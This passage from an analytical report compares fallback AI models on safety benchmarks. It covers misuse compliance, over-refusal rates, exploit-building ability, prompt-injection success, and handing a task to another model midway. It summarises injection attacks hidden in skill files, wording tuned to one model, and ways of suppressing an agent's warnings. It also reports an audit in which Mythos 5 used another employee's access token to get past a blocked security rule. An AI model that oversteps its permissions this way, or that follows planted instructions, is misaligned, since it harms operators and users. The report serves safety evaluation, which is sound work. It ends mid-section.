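| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 77% | 85% |

Sonnet 4.6 gave the fewest harmful answers to plain requests, by a small margin. But with coding tools, it complied with 23% of malicious requests, compared with 10% for Mythos 5 and 5% for Opus 4.8. A company that tested only plain requests might therefore choose Sonnet 4.6 as the fallback for Mythos 5, which would more than double compliance with malicious coding requests, while falling back to Opus 4.8 would halve it.

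Newer and more capable models didn't always resist misuse better. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview and at least as capable overall, yet it refused fewer malicious coding requests and computer tasks. Anthropic also found it slightly more cooperative with misuse in the audit.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request would score perfectly on the tests above, so tests of over-refusal are also needed. Anthropic gave the same models harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. Without any standing instructions, Mythos Preview refused about 1 in 10,000 requests and Mythos 5 about 3, while Opus 4.8 refused 35 per 10,000 and Sonnet 4.6 refused 40. Opus 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview, so a model's ability may affect over-refusal more than its age does.

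All of these rates are low, and a company can easily change them. When Anthropic added the standing instructions from its consumer website, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both refused 49 of every 10,000 harmless requests, and Sonnet 4.6 refused 91. Adding the instructions changed Fable 5's refusal rate more than switching to Opus 4.8 without them would have.

The differences are larger for security work. Anthropic gave each model coding requests that sound suspicious but are allowed, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Mythos 5 helped with 99.6% of them, Sonnet 4.6 with 97%, Opus 4.8 with 95% and Mythos Preview with 91%. An honest security engineer who falls back from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 would get no help with about one in 20 such requests, instead of about one in 280.

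Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview seem to differ mainly in how cautious they are. Mythos 5 was more helpful with permitted work, but it also complied with about twice as many malicious requests. Sonnet 4.6 was less helpful than Mythos 5 with permitted work and complied with more malicious requests, so it is worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. That is a more serious fault in a fallback model, because making the model more cautious would block more honest users as well as more attackers.

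### What the weaker model's help is worth to a hacker

Opus 4.8 refuses most malicious coding requests but complies with some. Anthropic measured what an attacker might gain from those responses with ExploitBench, a test that Lee and Brumley published in 2026. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build an exploit. The test awards up to 16 flags for progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. Software checks every flag, so a model can't get credit for a convincing description.

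Mythos 5 captured 78% of the flags over three attempts at each flaw, compared with 69% for Mythos Preview, 40% for Opus 4.8, and 34% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos 5 got as far as running its own code on more than half of the flaws. Anthropic switched off the safeguards for these tests and gave every model the same standard tools, so customers may see different results.

The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 varies enormously from one hacking task to another, as Anthropic's other tests show.

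| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 84% | 78% | 1.1 |
| Crash a program without any hints | 80% | 62% | 1.3 |
| Find a flaw and use it to alter the program's memory | 32% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Capture ExploitBench flags | 78% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Build a working exploit for part of Firefox | 88% | 9% | 10 |

The ratio is highest where the model must complete a long chain of steps. This fits the earlier calculation, in which small differences on each step multiplied into a large difference over the whole attack. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely turned it into a finished exploit. The test also left out some of the browser's defenses, so even a finished exploit couldn't alone have taken over a real user's computer.

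These figures can go into the harm formula, with the refusal rates for malicious coding requests as a rough guide to compliance. Mythos 5 complied with 10% of those requests and built a working Firefox exploit 88% of the time, which gives about 8.6 successes per 100 requests. Opus 4.8 complied with 5% and succeeded 9% of the time, which gives about 0.4. For the easier task of reproducing a known flaw, the estimates are 8.2 for Mythos 5 and 3.7 for Opus 4.8. Switching to Opus 4.8 therefore lowers the estimate for both tasks, but for reproducing a known flaw, nearly all of the reduction comes from Opus 4.8 refusing more often.

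Sonnet 4.6 would be a worse choice. It complied with 2.4 times as many malicious requests as Mythos 5, so switching to it reduces harm only if its help works less than 42% as often as Mythos 5's. That might well be true for Firefox exploits. But if Sonnet 4.6 could reproduce known flaws even half as often as Mythos 5, the switch would increase the number of successful attacks. These comparisons leave out Fable 5's classifiers, which would catch many of the requests before either model could help.

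The models also worked alone, whereas a real attacker may know a lot about hacking. An expert could perhaps finish an exploit that Opus 4.8 left half done. If so, the ratio of 10 overstates how much the weaker model protects against experts, though it may be about right for beginners.

An older model isn't always worse at a dangerous task. The UK AI Security Institute asked several models to attack a simulated industrial control system. Mythos Preview, the older model, completed the attack in three of ten attempts, while Mythos 5 never did.

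### Biology and influence campaigns

In biology, the weaker model is often still capable enough to be a concern. When Anthropic tested its models on practical virology questions that include images, Mythos 5 scored 56% and Opus 4.8 scored 47%, while human experts averaged 22%. On one of two long planning tasks in virology, the older Opus 4.7 scored 0.82 and Mythos 5 scored 0.77. Anthropic attributes Mythos 5's lower score to shorter answers that left out details the graders wanted, not to a real loss of ability. If an attacker mainly lacks specialist knowledge, switching to one of these older models would remove only part of the help the attacker gets.

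The gap between weaker and stronger models was clearer when a model had to decide which evidence to trust. In one experiment, models predicted whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. Some tasks supplied training data from a related virus, which could mislead a model that relied on it too heavily. Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 did worse with this data than without it, while Mythos 5 did about as well either way. This suggests using a weaker model hinders research more than it hinders answering questions.

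Anthropic's most striking biology result doesn't show how much a fallback would help, because every team in the experiment used Mythos 5. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, designed ways to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one, and the teams finished in 16 hours what graders estimated would take an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Teams using Opus 4.8 might have done nearly as well.

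Even Mythos 5 made mistakes that only an expert would notice. Specialists who tested it on chemical weapons found that it stated invented quantities as confidently as real ones. In biology, reviewers found occasional errors that would ruin a plan if nobody caught them. Users with more expertise got more out of the model. A weaker model probably makes more of these mistakes.

For political manipulation, the older Opus 4.8 was more useful to an attacker than Mythos 5. Anthropic removed much of the refusal training from versions of its models, then asked them to run influence campaigns on simulated social media. In a campaign to discourage people from voting, Opus 4.8 met 73% of the goals, Mythos 5 67% and Sonnet 4.6 42%. In a campaign to stir up social divisions, the figures were 55%, 47% and 34%. Mythos 5 was worse than Opus 4.8 at making its fake accounts behave convincingly and work together.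 The normal versions of these models refused almost at once, so the difference matters mainly to someone with a working jailbreak, who could benefit from a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

Attackers can also use a model to write jailbreaks for other models. In the 600 pairings, Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacking model's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score. Switching to a weaker model would therefore make this kind of help gradually worse, but at no point useless. Success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology than with scores in science and engineering. The researchers think this may be because a good jailbreak relies on persuasion.

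### When a jailbreak makes the answer worse

Getting past a model's refusal doesn't guarantee a useful answer. A jailbreak may wrap the question in a story, a code or a string of nonsense, any of which can distract the model from the question. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the jailbreak tax.

Some of Wang and colleagues' results suggest such a tax. MobileLLaMA, a model small enough for a phone, gave harmful answers to 77% of plain requests but only 41% of those with human-written jailbreaks. It rarely refused, so jailbreaks were unnecessary, and the extra text seems to have drawn its attention away from the question.

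Wang and colleagues also examined the answers that counted as successful attacks, and many were poor. In answers from the Dolly family, an early set of open models, about 80% of three-word sequences were repeats. A TinyLlama model that answered a question about hurting people kept repeating one obvious suggestion, with no practical detail. But these results don't show how much of the poor quality came from the jailbreaks, since weak models may write badly anyway. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the same model the same questions with and without a jailbreak, and check whether the answers were correct.

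Success rates in most jailbreak studies measure whether a model is willing to help more than whether its help works. These studies count a model as jailbroken whether it gives accurate instructions or repeats itself for a page, which makes very weak models look more dangerous than they are.

The tax could also make a fallback less protective than capability tests suggest. Anthropic ran its hacking tests with the safeguards off, so Mythos 5 could work at full strength. A real attacker might need an elaborate jailbreak to get help from a strong model when a plain request would work on a poorly trained weak one. The tax would then reduce the value of only the strong model's answer, which would narrow the gap between the two.

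### Attackers who use open models instead

An attacker who gets poor help from a company's fallback model can download an open model and remove its refusals. Panfilov and colleagues removed refusals from their attacking models, which kept their general abilities. Such a model complies with nearly every request, so its usefulness to an attacker depends on whether it is capable enough for the task.

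A weaker model can probably do some security work that could be misused. When Anthropic checked the findings behind the Fable 5 suspension, even Haiku 4.5 could produce the demonstration exploit. Opus 4.8 also came close to Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws. However, neither Haiku 4.5 nor Opus 4.8 is open, and a model that runs on an ordinary laptop may be much weaker than both. The Firefox results also suggest that most models still can't produce the hardest exploits, since even Opus 4.8 managed only 9%.

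If a free model can already do the task, neither refusing the attacker nor sending them to a weaker model prevents much harm. The company's choice of fallback still matters for the hardest exploits, because attackers have fewer alternatives.

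## Benchmarks of factual errors and admitted ignorance

For honest users, the main risk of a fallback is a wrong answer. The earlier calculation assumed that the weaker model made three times as many errors as the stronger one. Tests of factual knowledge show that this isn't always true, because some weak models often decline to answer.

### Right, wrong and abstained

When a question has one correct answer, a model can get it right, get it wrong or abstain. Accuracy is the share of questions it gets right. This measure doesn't separate false answers from admissions of ignorance, so two models with the same accuracy can mislead people at very different rates.

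Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 35 wrong and abstains on 5, while model B answers 30 correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 60. B gives half as many correct answers as A but fewer than a third as many wrong ones, so the size of the gap between them depends on the measure.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all questions | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 35% | 10% |
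| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 88% | 14% |
| Wrong, out of answers given | 37% | 25% |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | 25 | 20 |

Published "hallucination rates" are not all calculated the same way. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a leaderboard from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, divides them by the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. This second rate measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. A model that got 98 questions right and guessed wrongly on the other two would have a rate of 100%.

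The net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, and by that measure A is slightly better. B is better if a wrong answer does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good (the solution of 60 − 35p = 30 − 10p). A question about a drug dose easily meets that condition, provided the person can find the answer elsewhere when B abstains.

### Small and large models from OpenAI

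OpenAI's SimpleQA test consists of short factual questions. The company published results for GPT-5's reasoning models in three sizes, and for the older o3 and its small counterpart, o4-mini. None of the models could search the web. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
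| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-5 thinking nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

ChatGPT switched users from GPT-5 thinking to mini when they reached their limits. Per 100 questions, this fallback removes 14 wrong answers and 33 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. The answers mini does give are also less reliable, since more than half of them are wrong.

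Falling back from o3 to o4-mini, the same step one generation earlier, would have raised the share of wrong answers from 46% to 75%. O4-mini answered about as many questions correctly as GPT-5 thinking mini, but it almost never said "I don't know".

SimpleQA is much harder than everyday use. OpenAI also tested prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on, and used another model to count false claims rather than false answers. GPT-5 thinking's rate of false claims was 65% lower than o3's, a far bigger improvement than on SimpleQA. Human checkers agreed with the grading model only 75% of the time, though OpenAI found on inspection that the model usually caught more errors. On requests for long factual answers, such as biographies, OpenAI found lower error rates for the GPT-5 reasoning models than for o3 and o4-mini, with and without browsing. For that kind of work, a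 small new model may be a better fallback than a large old one.

For later models, OpenAI reran conversations in which users had reported a factual error. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that larger models tend to do better on this test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Sol and Luna make substantially fewer errors than the GPT-5.6 models they replace. A smaller or older fallback model is therefore likely to do worse on this test. However, the test includes only errors that users noticed, and unnoticed errors matter most to someone relying on a fallback. The test may also be unfair to older models, because it uses conversations in which earlier models had already failed.

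### Opus 4.8 against Mythos 5

Anthropic's main fallback for Fable 5 was a weaker model that misleads less. Anthropic gave its models four tests of factual recall without web search: hard questions written in-house, a revised SimpleQA, the questions behind the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and a Google test in twelve languages. It graded each response as right, wrong or an abstention, and reported the net score.

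Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, had a much higher net score than Opus 4.8 on all four tests because it got more questions right. Opus 4.8 improved on its predecessors mainly by abstaining when unsure, and it gave the fewest wrong answers of any Claude model compared on three of the four tests. Someone switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would therefore get fewer correct answers and, on most of these tests, fewer wrong ones.

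Opus 4.8 was also the best at rejecting false premises, followed by Mythos 5. Anthropic asked about each nonexistent thing twice, once directly and once in a question that assumed it existed, such as how people usually apply it. A model passed only if it rejected the premise both times. When the user proposed a wrong answer to a science or mathematics problem, Mythos 5 reached the right answer more often than any Opus model. Opus 4.8 may thus be less likely than Mythos 5 to invent a fact, but more likely to get a calculation wrong when the user has already gotten it wrong.

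An even older Opus would have been a worse fallback than Opus 4.8. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Opus 4.8 did so less often than Mythos 5, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did so more often.

### An independent leaderboard

Jackson, Keating and colleagues designed the test behind the leaderboard because most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The test deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions, and it covers subjects such as law, health, business and software.

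Claude Fable 5.2 led the 2026 version with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. This implies that it got about 12% wrong, so it gave a false answer to more than half of the questions it failed to answer correctly. For LFM3-1.7B, which its name suggests is a tiny model, that share was only 8%, so it got at most 8% of all the questions wrong, fewer than Fable 5.2. If it answers very few questions correctly, though, falling back to it for facts would be much like refusing.

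Strong models can also reliably admit when they don't know an answer. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate of any model that got at least 45% of the questions right. It got at most about 2% of all questions wrong, so hardly any fallback could improve on that.

Fable 5.2's score may include answers from an Opus model, because Artificial Analysis tested it with the default fallback switched on for questions that set off a classifier. The score therefore measures the service customers get, and is only weak evidence of how either model would have scored alone.

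Earlier results from the leaderboard show that the most accurate model can still have a high hallucination rate. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a developer's blog post from June, quotes its hallucination rate as 86%. If both figures describe the same setting, GPT-5.5 got about 37% of the questions wrong and abstained on most of the remaining 6%, which is close to model A's results. The post gives hallucination rates of 48% for Fable 5 and 36% for Opus 4.8, in line with Anthropic's own tests.

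The post attributes such results to size. Its best evidence is that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a rate of 94%, while GLM-5.2, with less than half as many, had 28%. But these models come from different companies, which may have trained them very differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain false answers in two stages, starting with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. To produce only true statements, the model would have to distinguish them from plausible false ones. They prove that its rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in making that distinction. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the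 training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The result applies to both large and small models, as long as their probabilities roughly match their training text.

Further training could teach the model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten prominent benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. A developer who wants to top those rankings will prefer model A to model B.

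"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 95% sure should then answer, but one that is 80% sure should abstain, because it would lose 1 point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1).

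OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, makes the argument most relevant to fallbacks, that a small model may recognize its limits more easily. A model with no knowledge of Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", whereas a model with a little knowledge of it has to estimate whether that is enough to answer.

The SimpleQA figures only partly support this. When they didn't answer correctly, GPT-5 thinking gave a false answer rather than abstaining 89% of the time, compared with 33% for mini and 35% for nano. But nano answered only half as many questions correctly as mini and was no more likely to abstain on the rest, and o4-mini, also a small model, gave a false answer 99% of the time. Being small may make it easier for a model to learn to abstain, but the model still has to learn it.

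Some evidence also favors larger and more capable models. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models could estimate fairly well how likely they were to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini abstained more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and suggests that reasoning may help a model recognize when it doesn't know an answer. A router or cascade that relies on a cheap model to signal uncertainty should therefore use one that has passed a test of abstention.

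None of these comparisons proves that scoring rules are to blame, because companies don't disclose how they trained each model to handle uncertainty. But the two small OpenAI models show that a developer can cut false answers by two-thirds with little change in accuracy.

### Health, law and mental-health conversations

In medicine, older models hallucinate much more often. Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* gives hallucination rates on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The rate was 1.6% for GPT-5 with reasoning, 12.9% for o3 and 15.8% for GPT-4o, so falling back from GPT-5 to GPT-4o would have raised it roughly tenfold.

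Age matters more than size on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's version of HealthBench for clinicians. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 out of 100, the smaller Terra 57.7 and Luna, the cheapest, 55.7. The older flagship GPT-5.5 scored 51.8. A hospital that needs a backup for Sol would lose fewer points by choosing Luna than by choosing GPT-5.5. The scores cover more than accuracy, so a model can lose points without stating anything false. GPT-6 Sol scored 3.8 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on the general HealthBench, and OpenAI links the drop to much shorter answers that left out details that would have earned points.

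For law, the best evidence concerns the consequences of errors. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 over 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. The figures aren't broken down by model, so they can't show whether weaker models were responsible. They also leave out false citations that nobody caught.

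In conversations about self-harm, weaker models sometimes do better. OpenAI tested its models in long, deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users and measured the share of replies that complied with its safety policies. The share was 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.5% for Luna, 94.7% for Terra and 97.7% for the older GPT-5.4. Switching from Sol to any of the other three would have reduced unsafe replies by at least a third. But GPT-5.5 would have been a poor choice, because it did about as badly as Sol on self-harm, and in conversations about other mental-health problems only 82% of its replies complied, against 99.1% of Sol's.

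OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so failures are much rarer in ordinary use. In a simulation based on real ChatGPT conversations, about 0.02% of Sol's replies broke the mental-health rules, compared with 0.03% of GPT-5.5's. A company can also fix such a weakness without switching models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely corrected this by changing the standing instructions on its consumer website.

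### Users who don't know that the model has changed

These tests measure how often a model is wrong, but the harm also depends on how often people notice the errors. The earlier calculation was based on the assumption that users miss fewer of a weak model's errors because those errors are cruder. No benchmark described here tests this assumption, because the graders already know the right answer or can look it up.

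A user who doesn't know about a switch will probably keep checking answers as often as before. On SimpleQA, someone who checked one answer in five and caught every error among those would miss 32 errors per 100 questions from GPT-5 thinking and 21 from mini, so an unannounced switch to mini would do no harm in this respect. A switch from o3 to o4-mini would raise the number of missed errors from 37 to 60. The user might also take "I don't know" from what seems to be the company's best model as a sign that nobody knows, and stop looking.

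Anthropic's apps tell users which model has answered after a fallback from Fable 5. How much that helps depends on whether users know what the name implies. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* points out that even a model that tracks its own uncertainty well internally doesn't automatically convey it to the user. Researchers could test whether a notice is enough by switching models while people do real work, telling only half of them, and counting the errors left in each group's work.

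## Tests of agents under attack and of tasks handed over midway

When an AI agent falls back partway through a task, the fallback model normally gets the same tools and permissions, a half-finished plan, and everything the primary model has read, which may include an attacker's instructions. It can also inherit the results of the primary model's misbehavior. In one of Anthropic's simulated audits, Mythos 5 had to submit a code change, but a security rule blocked the usual tool. The model found another employee's access token, wrote in its reasoning that using it was "ethically questionable", and used it anyway. A fallback model that took over at that point would have had a working token and a task that seemed to be going well.

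### Prompt injection from one Claude generation to the next

The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 compares several Claude models on tests of prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan ran one of these tests, using attacks that human testers had written and that had worked against several models. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed was 4.8% for Mythos 5, the best result Anthropic had then seen on this benchmark, compared with 6.1% for Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. The chance that a single attempt would succeed was 0.1% for all three. Falling back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would therefore double the chance of success for an attacker who makes 100 attempts, but make almost no difference for one who makes a single attempt.

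Three more tests used attackers who refined their methods with practice. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting. "Computer use" means operating a computer through its screen.

| Task | Safeguards | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | None | 0.45% | 0% | 7.0% | 12.7% |
| Coding | On | 0.41% | 0% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
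| Computer use | None | 0.82% | 0.43% | 7.1% | 12.0% |
| Computer use | On | 0.46% | 0.32% | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| Web browsing | None | 29.7% | 5.9% | 31.5% | 50.7% |
| Web browsing | In use in June 2026 | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 24.7% |
| Web browsing | Updated | 0% | 0% | 0.08% | 1.2% |

With safeguards on, falling back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would make attacks about five times as likely to succeed in coding and 11 times as likely in computer use. In web browsing, the same switch would have made attacks much less likely to succeed, because the safeguards then in use worked far better for Opus 4.8. Updated safeguards nearly closed that gap. Without safeguards, the two models were about equally easy to hijack in a browser, so a company that tests its fallback model without the safeguards it will use could misjudge which model is easier to attack.

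Sonnet 4.6 did worst in every row, though its coding results look worse than they should. The attacking software had practiced on earlier models, including Sonnet 4.6, before Anthropic used it against the newer ones. Real attackers have also had longer to practice on older models, so this bias partly reflects a real disadvantage of falling back to one.

The amount of reasoning also affects how often attacks succeed. Without reasoning or safeguards, the success rate against Opus 4.8 rose to 17% in coding but fell to 18% in web browsing. A service that turns off its fallback model's reasoning to save time or money would have to test that setting separately.

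### Attacks tuned to one model

In 2026, Saban released a set of attack runs that included small models, which Bhatti and Vaddina reanalyzed. The attacks hid instructions to leak data in skill files, which agents load to learn how to do a task. They succeeded in about half of 1,342 undefended runs. Success rates for individual models ranged from 26% for Sonnet 4.6 to 94%. Sonnet 4.6 also judged the runs, so its own rate may be too low.

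Attacks using the most common wording hijacked GPT-5.4 mini only slightly more often than the full GPT-5.4, 54% of the time compared with 50%. When the attacker could choose the most effective wording for each model, the rates rose to 96% for mini and 63% for the full model. A test that uses only the common wording may therefore understate how much more vulnerable the smaller model is to an attack tailored to it. The evidence for this is weak because the runs with different wordings also differed in their setup. After matching the setups, Bhatti and Vaddina found that choosing the wording for each model raised average success across the five models by either 15 points or only 2, depending on how they weighted the runs.

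An attack that works on one model can fail completely on another. One wording succeeded 88% of the time against Sonnet 4.6, while four others never did. Bhatti and Vaddina also cite research in which attacks developed on open models worked less than 2% of the time on three of four leading models and 7.7% on the fourth. Switching models may therefore stop an injection written for the primary model. But Anthropic publishes the names of its fallback models, so an attacker can prepare for both.

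Weak models can also resist injection because they aren't capable of much. In AgentDojo, an older collection of tests in which agents encounter planted instructions, Bhatti and Vaddina found three models that ranked in the safest quarter but completed fewer of the user's tasks than the median model. Such a model would be a poor fallback for anyone who needs the task finished.

### Using the model's own warning as a trigger

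In Saban's runs, the attack succeeded 0.4% of the time when the agent remarked on the planted instructions and 63% of the time when it didn't. The agent's own warning might therefore be a useful signal for deciding whether to switch models. Bhatti and Vaddina estimated the effect of a rule based on that signal. The primary model continues if it warns about an injection, since it is already declining to follow the instructions, and another model does the task instead if it doesn't.

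Bhatti and Vaddina calculated the estimate offline, without running this system, from logged runs in which each model had done the whole task alone. They assumed that any warning would come before the primary model did harm, and that the fallback model would start from scratch and face the same attack. The estimate therefore doesn't account for the half-finished work that makes a real handover difficult.

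Most of the models rarely or never gave a warning, so the fallback model handled 94% to 98% of tasks. The table shows how estimated harm changes when an attacker switches from the most common wording to one chosen for the models in use. Each range covers four ways of matching and weighting the runs.

| What the attacker knows | Change in estimated harm |
|---|---|
| The primary model | −10.6 to −4.9 points |
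| The primary model, with Sonnet 4.6 excluded as a fallback | +2.3 to +8.9 points |
| The primary and fallback models | +2.6 to +11.9 points |

An attacker who tunes the attack to the primary model thus does less harm on average if Sonnet 4.6 is among the possible fallbacks, and more if it isn't. Sonnet 4.6 was vulnerable only to the most common wording, so an attack that drops that wording to get past the primary model no longer works on Sonnet 4.6. The new wording works at least as well as the old one on the other fallback models.

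Attackers can also suppress the warning by changing the wording. GPT-5.4 gave a warning in 23% of runs with one wording and 3% with another. Knowing how often the primary model notices an attack is therefore not enough to predict how much harm the whole system allows.

Bhatti and Vaddina looked for tests in which an agent switches models midway while under attack and found none. The available evidence comes from tests of handovers with no planted attack and tests of how models continue harmful work.

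### How much work the fallback model inherits

Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, which tests building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, but only after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Because the classifiers fired so consistently on its hacking tests, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on them and gives attackers no extra uplift. It published no separate hacking scores for Fable 5. The conclusion would be safe if Opus 4.8 started each task from scratch, but it may get further than it would alone if it continues from 27 turns of a stronger model's work.

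How much further depends on when the hard part comes. Opus 4.8 usually failed at the last step of the Firefox test, and a switch after 27 turns would normally leave it to attempt that step on its own. But 27 is an average, so the switch could have come much later in some runs, and those would be the most dangerous.

Anthropic also had an AI attacker try to get several models to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker could split a task into smaller pieces and go back after a block. It completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8 behind its default safeguards. Anthropic had chosen tasks that models like Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do, so Opus 4.8's lower capability offered little protection. If the service had passed the requests blocked on Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, the attacker would probably have completed many more tasks.

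Classifiers also interrupt ordinary programming. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of real-world tasks in a command-line environment, Fable 5 hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. If the uninterrupted attempts went as well as Mythos 5's did on average, the interrupted ones scored about 70%, well below Opus 4.8's usual score. The handover may have hurt performance, or the flagged tasks may have been harder.

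Results from an outside test point slightly the other way. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent evaluations, covers Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of the tasks in which Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the first group when it worked alone. The inherited work may have helped a little, or the tasks in the second group may have been easier.

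The evaluators had to search logs to learn which model had done the work, because Claude Code recorded the switch separately from the answer. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*, the institute's own testing software marks the point of the switch and counts later turns that go straight to the fallback model. When the fallback model answers, however, Anthropic's API doesn't report which kind of danger the classifier detected, such as hacking or biology.

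### Experiments on switching models midway

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had each of nine models write the last reply in conversations that another model had begun. They defined the effect of a switch from model A to model B as

effect = B's score after A's turns − B's score after its own turns

The study used 200 conversations from each of two tests. One asks questions about a passage, and the other adds instructions over three turns, such as on format or length. On the instruction test, a quarter of the switches had a statistically significant effect, and the effects ranged from about −8 to +13 percentage points.

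Weak models often did better when a strong model had written the earlier turns. GPT-5 nano scored 13 points higher when it took over from Sonnet 4.5 and 11 points higher when it took over from GPT-5.2. Taking over from a weaker model could also hurt a better one, and Haiku 4.5 lost almost 8 points after GPT-5 nano. These results are encouraging for falling back from a strong model to a weak one. But the baseline is the weak model used throughout, so they don't show that switching is better than staying with the strong model.

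Khraishi and colleagues think the new model tends to copy the format and habits of the earlier replies. On the passage test, models sometimes stuck to earlier answers even though they could still check the passage. The experiment involved no attackers, but the same tendency could lead a fallback model to accept the conclusions of a hijacked primary model.

A simple formula explains 70% to 74% of the variation among switches:

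effect ≈ average effect + influence of A + susceptibility of B

A company with nine models could therefore roughly predict the effects of all 72 possible switches from one influence score and one susceptibility score for each model. But a model's susceptibility on one test poorly predicted its susceptibility on the other, so the company would have to measure susceptibility on its own kind of work.

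Returning to the primary model may be riskier than leaving it. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) studied agents that keep a history from one work session to the next. A weaker model generally performed better with a stronger model's history than with its own, while a stronger model performed worse with a weaker model's history than with its own. This held even when the earlier sessions had been equally successful. The paper recommends passing on the full history when switching to a weaker model and a summary when switching to a stronger one. An outage can involve both kinds of switch, since Claude Code returns to the primary model afterward.

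The most direct experiment on agents is in *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026), which copied the state of live programming tasks 30% or 70% of the way through and had either the same model or a different one continue from the copy. The models were two small members of Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 14 billion and 4 billion parameters. After an early switch to the smaller model, 77% of runs took a different action at the next step, compared with 6% when the larger model carried on. On a scale from 0 (identical actions) to 1 (completely different actions), early switches to the smaller model averaged 0.90 and late ones 0.61.

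Gonuguntla suggests that agents should switch to a weaker model once most of the work is done. That makes sense for honest users, but the same reasoning favors switching early when the user is an attacker, because a late switch preserves more of the strong model's work. The experiment can't show how much the timing affects success, since the models solved at most 3% of the tasks in any set of runs. The larger model solved only one task in the runs used to test switching down, and the smaller model failed to finish it from either handover point.

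The experiment also casts doubt on estimates from logged runs. Gonuguntla used each model's separate runs to predict what would happen after a switch. The method missed all three successes after a switch and predicted two that never happened. Bhatti and Vaddina's estimate avoids part of this problem because the fallback model starts over, but it therefore provides little evidence about a fallback model that continues the same run.

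### Continuing another model's harmful work

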